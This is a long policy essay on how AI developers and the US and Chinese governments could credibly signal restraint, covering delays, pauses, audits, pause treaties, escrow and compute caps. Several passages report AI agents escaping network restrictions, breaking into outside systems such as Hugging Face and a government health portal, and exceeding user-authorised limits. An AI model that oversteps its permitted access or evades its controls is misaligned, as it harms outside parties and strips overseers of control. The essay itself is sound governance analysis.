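| Six companies sign the White House accord, September 2026 | No | The signatures are, the conduct is not | Small | Yes, without legal penalty |
| Companies publish safety frameworks | No, where the law requires them | The text is, compliance is not | Small | The company can revise them |
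| Anthropic delays its next model, November 2026 | Yes | Perhaps through METR | At least six weeks | Not the lost time |

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes Anthropic's decision to delay releasing Claude. Anthropic had trained an early version by 2022 but held it back because it did not want to speed up the race between AI developers. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, which started a rush among its competitors. Anthropic released Claude the following March, once the public already had comparable systems. The brief classifies the revenue Anthropic gave up by waiting as an instalment cost.

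A careless company would have given up a lot by delaying, since whoever released first could win the users whom ChatGPT won. But Anthropic had explained the delay in the middle of a long document on its website, and the CSET brief judged that the signal went largely unnoticed. The delay also could not restrain OpenAI, which did not know about it in time. The brief contrasts the delay with the detailed account of GPT-4's risks that OpenAI published in 2023. According to the brief, the rush over ChatGPT had overshadowed that account. Toner was then on OpenAI's board, and the comparison angered Altman. The board dismissed him that November, but he soon returned.

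OpenAI's pauses in 2026 delayed its own work, which a statement alone would not have done, but an accident forced them. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning intended for its next products for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training got past the company's network restrictions, and OpenAI then announced a much wider pause for its most capable models. It said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

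A careless company would probably also have paused if its systems were attacking outsiders and the authorities were watching. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, citing 80 incidents that the state said showed a "loss of control". The attacks are evidence about how careful the company had been, so an observer who learned of the attacks and the pause together might reasonably trust OpenAI less than before. That observer could learn more from how OpenAI resumed than from the pause. A company that restarts only after passing a test it announced in advance gives up the freedom to choose when to restart, which a company waiting for the headlines to fade keeps.

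Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users had authorised during internal tests. OpenAI gave up revenue by shelving it, and a careless company might have taken the risk. Still, business customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and another public accident would have hurt OpenAI. The decision fits a careful developer somewhat better than a careless one, but ordinary product testing could also have led to it.

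Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, agreeing to internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and carries no legal penalty. Every company the government gathered signed it, including ones that had made no offer like Anthropic's, so signing could not show which developers were careful. OpenAI presented its November agreements as part of its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord was weaker than the pledge, but it gave OpenAI a reason to admit assessors. It also let OpenAI measure itself against a lower standard.

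Published safety frameworks once had some value as signals because developers published them voluntarily. California and the European Union now require them in some form, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that OpenAI wrote it to meet baseline legal requirements. A document that every large developer must publish is poor evidence about any one of them, though it gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic already keeps one framework for the law and another for real use, and he doubts that any reporting rule could be hard for a determined company to game.

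### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed five principles for legislation and described steps Anthropic had taken alone. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January to improve its security and alignment. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also moved more than 100 employees from capabilities to alignment and security, and had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

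No incident forced Anthropic to wait in November, which makes this delay more informative than OpenAI's pauses. It also differs from Anthropic's own pause in the summer, when the company stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks after its models broke into outside organisations during tests. Anthropic's policy does not seem to have required the delay either. The revised policy requires the company to stop only if it has a significant lead, and Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which hardly meets that condition. If Anthropic's lead was three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of it.

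Other motives for the delay are possible, since Anthropic would want to protect a valuable new model from thieves even if it cared nothing for anyone else's safety, and its computers could do profitable work in the meantime. Outsiders also cannot tell whether training would have started in November. METR's team may be able to, since it sees internal systems, and checking such claims could be among the most useful things embedded evaluators do. Rivals could not confirm Claude's delay in 2022, but an assessor both companies trust could confirm one in 2026 without revealing how the model works.

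Amodei also described a 14-day wait during which Anthropic does not use a newly trained frontier model for research on its successors, except for safety work. He wants Congress to make all developers wait 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to keep people involved as AI systems take over more of the work of building AI. That feedback loop could let one developer quickly pull far ahead of the others, and early promises are least reliable when power shifts this way. Slowing the loop would also give rivals more time to respond to a developer that broke its word.

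Rivals did not follow at once. Freedom Bunker's hostile article *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also suspended general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, while Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. The article quotes Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, who argued that rules only companies with large legal teams could afford to follow would let incumbents shut out newcomers. By that reasoning, even a careless incumbent might gladly accept a limit that hurt smaller competitors more than itself, so Amodei's call for regulation is weaker evidence of caution than the delay, which hurt only Anthropic.

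### Pausing together

A delay by one company is of limited use if others use the time to overtake it. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a joint procedure in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and notify the others, who would pause related work. They would resume only after studying the danger, putting safeguards in place and meeting agreed safety thresholds.

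Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to arrange a coordinated pause. Public pressure alone could enforce the pause. Developers could sign an agreement, which would raise the antitrust problem most directly. They could all hire a single auditor and promise to pause if any of their models failed its tests. Or the law could require the tests and the pause.

The version with a single auditor comes closest to what developers began to build in 2026, because METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. But METR has no power to stop either company, and at OpenAI it examines only one training run. Neither company has promised to pause because of a result at the other. Unless the auditor chose the tests, such a promise would also give each company a reason not to look too closely for its own failures, since a failure would halt everyone's work and the company would be blamed.

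Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, proposes a different kind of promise, in which a developer whose model gains a certain dangerous ability must delay training or release until certain protections are in place. People who disagree about when the danger will come can agree on such a rule, since a sceptic expects never to have to obey it. This also makes the promise a weak signal, because a careless developer that thinks the condition is far away can make it as readily as a careful one.

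Anthropic's policy was an early commitment of this type, and its February 2026 revision shows how such a commitment can fail when no outside party enforces it. Amodei's proposal for checkpoints would add legal enforcement. Once a model reached a defined threshold, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before going further, and a regulator could block the model.

Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI until 2024, has argued for years that developers need better ways to prove their claims. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which he wrote with more than fifty colleagues, notes that a company can make safety promises that outsiders cannot test. It recommends research on institutional tools such as outside audits and rewards for finding flaws, software that records how a developer built a system, and hardware that could show how much computing power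 a company had used. This research would give careful developers more steps they can take that careless ones cannot easily copy.

Some of those tools now exist. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes tests in which Google DeepMind cannot see the evaluator's questions, so it cannot prepare its model for them. The same survey reports that in January 2026 Brundage launched AVERI, which promotes audits of AI companies, and published four levels of assurance with 47 co-authors. The lowest covers an audit of a system over a limited period. The highest calls for continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive its auditors. A customer choosing a model might be satisfied with the lowest level, but a rival deciding whether it is safe to slow down needs something much closer to the highest. Transluce's six weeks and Apollo's four months at OpenAI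 fall well short of that.

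## Restraint between governments on AI

An AI company that breaks its word has to answer to courts and regulators at home, but the governments of the United States and China answer to no higher authority. Each also has more to fear than losing a market, because a rival with far better AI might threaten its survival. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival. Both work at AI policy institutes, and they apply Quek's four kinds of cost to a government that may soon become vastly stronger.

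### The fear of an unanswerable lead

Patell and Guest define powerful AI as systems that outperform humans across most or all cognitive tasks. The United States might build it well before anyone else, since it already has several advantages and a small lead could compound. The country could then design new weapons, launch devastating cyberattacks or interfere in other countries' politics. Some writers expect the United States to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let it get what it wanted in every field indefinitely. Patell and Guest use "trampling" to mean turning that advantage against another country's survival. A government that expected to be trampled might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war.

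They say it is not at all clear that such an advantage is possible, because the leader would have to reduce its rival's retaliation to a level it could bear. Fear of such an advantage could still start a war. Companies, not the government, build American AI, but that would do little to ease the fear. When Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo reached superhuman play at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers linked its abilities to American state power.

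Patell and Guest define restraint as deciding not to threaten a rival's survival even when able to do so. Restraint in this sense does not require the United States to slow down. They answer the objection that it would help adversaries by arguing that a war with a major power would do the United States great harm even if it won.

In their game, the rival attacks if it expects to lose more from being trampled than from war. Suppose it would lose 10 from war and 100 from being trampled. It then holds back as long as it puts the chance of being trampled at 10% or less. If it were certain that the United States would gain the advantage, it would need to be 90% confident that the United States would not trample it. Now suppose it sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible and, if so, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first. The chance of facing a dominant United States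 is then only 25%, and 60% confidence is enough. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Patell and Guest think restraint is more feasible under realistic doubt than in the hardest case, where US dominance is certain. A rival that expects to catch up also needs reassurance only until it does.

### When the promiser becomes far stronger

Patell and Guest think powerful AI would make the power-shift problem worse, because a penalty that looks ruinous now may look trivial after AI has made the economy many times larger.

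Suppose, as in the earlier extension of Kydd's two-round game, that a lead in AI raises a hostile state's later prize from 2 to *G*. With trust at *t*, that state imitates a benign one unless the first-round stakes are at least *Gt*, while a benign state will risk at most 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). A first step can meet both conditions only if *G* is at most 2/(1 − 2*t*), which is 6 with trust at one third and 2.5 with trust at 10%. This calculation does not come from Kydd or from Patell and Guest. Above that limit, any step tempting enough to expose a hostile state is too dangerous for a benign one. Permanent dominance might be worth far more than three times an ordinary success, so when governments have little trust in each other, there may be no opening concession that shows whether the state about to take the lead is hostile or benign.

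A penalty can reopen the window. If a hostile state forfeits *m* whenever it exploits a restrained rival, its prize falls from *G* to *G* − *m*. For a prize of 20, the penalty must be at least 14 when trust is one third and 17.5 when trust is 10%. The penalty can be smaller than the prize because the hostile state also gives something up in the first round.

Patell and Guest add a type-shift problem, meaning that a state's aims can change. New officials take over, and existing ones may want more as dominance comes within reach. In the example above, a rival fully convinced of American good faith today would still attack if it were sure of American dominance and put the chance of a later change in American aims above 10%. Rosato made a similar objection to signals in general. Israel was protected against such a change in Egypt in 1981 because it still held part of Sinai when Sadat died.

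### The four kinds of cost, tried against a huge prize

In Patell and Guest's game, the United States knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its rival does not. The United States sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival holds back, the United States gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it.

Sunk costs cannot distinguish a restrained government from an aggressive one here. Suppose the United States would lose 10 in a war and an aggressive US government would value domination at 50. A restrained government would give up as much as 10 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would give up as much as 60, because it would avoid the war and also gain domination. The aggressive government would therefore match any sunk cost that a restrained one would accept. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since the United States would owe them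 whether or not it kept its promise.

Tying hands has the merit that a government is penalized only if it breaks its word. In the example, a penalty of 50 would stop even an aggressive United States from using its advantage, so the rival could relax without knowing which kind of government it faced. But a penalty that large is hard to find. Voters might not punish the breach, as Yoder warned about reassurance in general. Foreign governments punish one another in later dealings, but a dominant United States might no longer need to deal with them. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since a country that could prosper by out-inventing everyone would lose something by ruling as a tyrant instead. They doubt that this is enough by itself.

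Tied hands can expose an aggressive government only in an unusual case. The government must fear leaving its advantage unused at least as much as it fears war today, for instance because it expects the rival to catch up, and the penalty in the example must be at least 60. Such a government would rather fight at once than make a promise it would have to keep, so the rival would learn that it is aggressive by going to war with it.

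Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reducible costs, which the sender recovers if it keeps its word. The United States could place something valuable in escrow with a third party and lose it if it broke its promise. This doesn't depend on angry voters or powerful foreigners, but it raises three practical questions.

- When does the United States get the deposit back? If the date is fixed, an aggressive government can wait for it. Patell and Guest suggest depositing AI chips in a country where Washington has little control. Americans could go on using the chips remotely for as long as the arrangement lasted, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. Alternatively, the holder could return the deposit a set time after American AI reached some agreed level, which would give rivals a period of safety in which to negotiate or catch up.

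- How large should it be? A sum that strains American politics today might mean little to a country that powerful AI had enriched. The deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI cannot multiply, such as prized historical artefacts.

- What stops a dominant state from taking it back by force? The holder could destroy the deposit at the first sign of an attack, so an aggressor would have to strike the rival and the holder at the same moment.

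### Taking the option away

A government could also try to make trampling impossible instead of costly, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. Its AI systems might lack the dangerous abilities or refuse to use them even when an operator asked, though developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. A rival would have to believe that the systems it knows about are safe and that no secret ones exist. Biopreparat posed the same problem for the Biological Weapons Convention. Even an AI that did only ordinary research might invent a weapon that worked without AI, and a constrained system might help to build an unconstrained successor.

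The constraint could instead be built into the weapons. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. A shield would have to recognise an attack, and both its owner and the enemy would have reasons to deceive it. A missile that disables itself on entering a certain country's airspace has a simpler task, because it only has to detect its own location. The United States would also have to convert enough of its arsenal that the remaining weapons could not carry out an attack on that country.

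Patell and Guest's most drastic idea is automatic degradation, in which a first strike by the United States would lock or destroy some of its own key assets, such as the power supply of military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar mechanism, under which UN sanctions returned after a party reported a serious breach unless the Security Council voted to prevent it. With data centres, a false alarm could be disastrous, and an enemy might try to cause one. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree today to give up its sovereignty in these ways, and they are not sure that it should.

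They also list measures that need no new technology. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, but it would have to word the demand carefully. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack by AI-derived weapons might not meet either condition.

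Patell and Guest hope that several weak measures together will reassure a rival when one alone would not. This works only if the measures would not all fail at once. A new president could replace the officials and withdraw the executive policies within a few weeks, so a law addresses the type-shift problem better than several such measures. New rules for secret weapons programmes could also frighten a rival by suggesting that such weapons are near.

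### When pausing serves a state's own interest

The incentives change if powerful AI endangers the country that builds it. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), imagine that the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligent system if it builds one, with human survival at stake. If it holds back, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build one, which it regards as equally bad. It therefore builds. But if its estimate for China fell below 10%, it would do better to wait, so reassurance could change the decision without changing either country's goals.

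Researchers at KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute and other institutions have built a fuller model. In a preprint that nobody has yet peer-reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let two states each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence. A winner that has raced loses control 15% of the time, a figure they chose after reviewing surveys of AI researchers. The outcome depends on four quantities:

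- how far one state is ahead;
- how much better it is to win than to lose, from 0 for no difference to 1 for winner takes all;
- how bad losing control would be for everyone, where 1 is as bad as a safe victory is good;
- how uncertain the route to superintelligence is.

The table applies their formulas with low uncertainty. It shows how bad each state must think a loss of control would be before it prefers to pause when its rival pauses.

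| Situation | Leader's threshold | Laggard's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Level, winner takes all | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| Level, winner's advantage of 0.7 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Leader has an 88% chance of winning, winner takes all | None, it always prefers to pause | 3.56 |
| Leader has a 98% chance of winning, winner takes all | None, it always prefers to pause | 4.09 |

Roussel and colleagues describe four "worlds". In Preemption both states race, because each fears losing more than it fears the technology. In Safe Harmony both pause. In Trust, as in the Stag Hunt, each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race are in Trust if they put the cost of losing control between 1.59 and 8.86. In Subversion the leader pauses and the laggard races. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning, this happens at costs between 1.35 and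 3.56, and racing while the leader pauses raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

Costly signals can work only in Trust. In Preemption and Subversion, at least one state would race even if it were certain that the other would pause, much as Evangelista thought the United States preferred to keep arming in 1955. Evidence of its rival's good intentions could not change such a state's decision, though evidence about the danger could.

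Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger of AI is rising, and that an agreed moratorium may therefore be closer than people assume. Much of their evidence consists of open letters, American polls and Western policy from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which his successor revoked. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. They cite China's signing of the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, but otherwise say little about opinion in Beijing, which matters most if China is the laggard. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real races unfold over time, that involving more countries would probably make a pause harder, and that states may disagree about the danger.

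### Amodei's ladder and the chip controls

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps, the last of which was for governments to seek agreement with China. According to Aditya Sinha, a columnist for The New Indian Express, Amodei proposed four levels of agreement, rising from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level in between is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI systems build their successors. Amodei modelled his proposal on SALT, the strategic arms talks that led to limits on American and Soviet missiles in the 1970s.

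Almost no government would gain from giving terrorists a plague, so the lowest level is easy to accept and agreeing to it would prove little. Agreeing to the speed limit would be much more informative, but Sinha objects that nothing can measure self-improvement from outside, whereas satellites could count missiles. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering questions.

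Sinha also sees a contradiction in the plan. Amodei asks the United States to slow down while widening its lead over China through chip controls, tighter security and action against Chinese firms that train their models on the output of American ones. Beijing could see this as an attempt to freeze a lead. Anthropic's essay on two scenarios for 2028 would not dispel that impression, since the company argues there that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and that their task is "largely to avoid squandering our advantage".

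The objection is sound by the standard of costly signals. An American government that wanted to dominate China would gladly accept a slowdown that kept its rival behind, so offering one would not distinguish it from a benign government. The race model adds a further difficulty, because China's threshold for pausing rises from 1.59 to 3.56 and then to 4.09 as the American lead grows. Sinha reads the model as showing that Subversion ends when the laggard comes to fear catastrophe more, not when its chip supply falls. Roussel and colleagues do not discuss chips, but their formula for the laggard supports his reading.

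The same formulas give the best case for chip controls. When the leader has an 88% chance of winning, a laggard that keeps racing while the leader pauses wins 38% of the time. When the leader's chance is 98%, that laggard wins only 8% of the time. A wider lead therefore makes it safer for the United States to pause alone, but makes China less likely to join. Which effect matters more depends on whether Washington wants time for its own safety work or an agreement with China.

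US officials have talked about AI as if the winner would take everything. Sinha quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that if China led, nothing else would matter. If both governments believe this, they have the least room to agree under the model.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In 2023 the United States issued a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Dozens of countries have endorsed it, but China has not, and the declaration is not binding. In November 2024 Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was cheap talk, because neither government could check the other's command system and neither had any reason to want a machine to start a nuclear war.

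The United States and China began talks on AI in 2026 as part of trade negotiations. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry said that the two sides held their first AI dialogue that September, during the eighth round of economic consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the texts in which both governments publicly committed to these steps. The texts match almost word for word, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where Beijing wrote "AI".

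Bessent said on 10 or 11 November that the two governments also expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

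In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo says each government would still have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, said the September results may already be near the most that relations between the two countries allow, because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He still thought talking could help each side understand the risks.

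Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, and it came from a different American president. But no written statement from the talks mentioned it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Nobody has said what "involved" means, and an officer who approved each machine recommendation in a few seconds would satisfy Bessent's wording. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

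Three days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its chip controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule took effect on the day the two presidents met, and that China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. Osgood had advised against mixing concessions with threats because each undermines the other. Here the concession was spoken while the restriction had legal force, so a cautious Chinese official had reason to give the restriction more weight.

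Xi publicly called for the United States and China to work together on AI safety, while Trump opposed any global rules that might control or stifle the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said both leaders wanted regulations. Xi gave up little by taking his position, since common rules would probably slow the leading country more.

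George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thought that progress on farm goods could build mutual trust. It might improve the mood, but it has the same weakness as Kydd's trade treaty, since a government can keep a promise to buy soybeans and still hide a data centre. Trump and Xi were expecting to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

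### Four steps, from cheap to dear

A rival would learn more from any of the four steps below than from a joint statement. The table rates each step on the four questions drawn from Kydd's model and shows whether a rival could check it now.

| Step | Dearer to a hostile government? | Visible to the rival? | Stakes | Reversible? | Checkable today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident data | Slightly | Only incidents that reach outsiders | Small | Yes, by falling silent | In part |
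| Giving notice of large training runs | Somewhat | The building is, the training is not | Small to moderate | Yes | Hardly |
| Admitting foreign inspectors | Yes, if they choose where to look | Yes, at declared sites | Moderate, since they may learn secrets | Yes, but everyone would notice | At declared sites, if governments allowed it |
| Capping computing power | Yes | Chips partly, their use only with inspectors | Large | Yes, unless the chips are destroyed, but not the lost time | Not without inspectors |

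Sharing incident data is a modest first step because it reveals a government's mistakes but not its best technology. A hostile government could report small accidents and hide the revealing ones, as Soviet officials hid the cause of the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk. But AI accidents often reach other people's computers, so a rival may notice them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and VOA reports that Australia accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health portal. If a rival noticed three in ten serious incidents on its own, a government that concealed five would have only a 17% chance of keeping them all hidden. Regular, complete reports would therefore become better evidence over time, as Osgood expected of small steps.

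If a government gave notice of a large training run, its rival would know when a more capable model was coming. Giving notice would help a benign government show that it was not planning a surprise, whereas a hostile one would lose the advantage of surprise. But the rival could not tell whether it had heard about every run, because satellites and electricity use can reveal a large data centre but not what it is computing. Notice would also prove nothing about restraint unless the government could have kept the run secret.

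Foreign inspectors could see more. The Soviet Union let Americans live beside a missile factory under the INF treaty, so even bitter rivals can accept intrusive inspections. An AI laboratory is harder to open because inspectors could learn a better training method for their own country to use, a risk that counting missiles does not carry. Patell and Guest also point out that developers can cheaply remove a model's refusal training after an inspection. An inspector who tested a model in March could not be sure that the government was still using the same version in June.

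Of these steps, a cap on computing power would require governments to give up the most, and it has the most detailed plan. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Intelligence agencies would trace existing chips through supply records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Outside monitored sites, nobody could gather more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

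The 16-chip limit would make a small hidden cluster nearly useless for a forbidden run. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, sixteen of them would need about two years to reach the banned amount of computation. They would pass the monitoring threshold in about a week, however, so cheats could still do medium-sized runs unseen.

Scher and colleagues want chips that can report their own use without revealing secrets, but engineers have not yet developed tamper-resistant versions. Until they do, inspectors would need continuous physical access. A cap on computing power also becomes less effective as programmers learn to do more with the same amount. The draft therefore restricts research as well, and would check compliance partly by interviewing the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills. Like work on germ weapons, this research would be harder to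 detect than an anti-satellite test, which leaves debris. Scher and colleagues think their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they see no political will for it and propose building up to it in stages.

A cap on computing power could also answer the charge of freezing the American lead, if it were equal for both countries. Chip controls limit only China. An equal cap would hurt the United States more, since it has more computing power to give up, so an American government that hoped to dominate would refuse it. Accepting one would therefore reassure Beijing in a way that a slowdown combined with chip controls cannot. This fits Yoder's rule that an arms agreement must favour the receiver of a signal to prove anything about the sender. An American president would have to defend the cap to a Congress that had heard for years that the lead kept the country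 safe.
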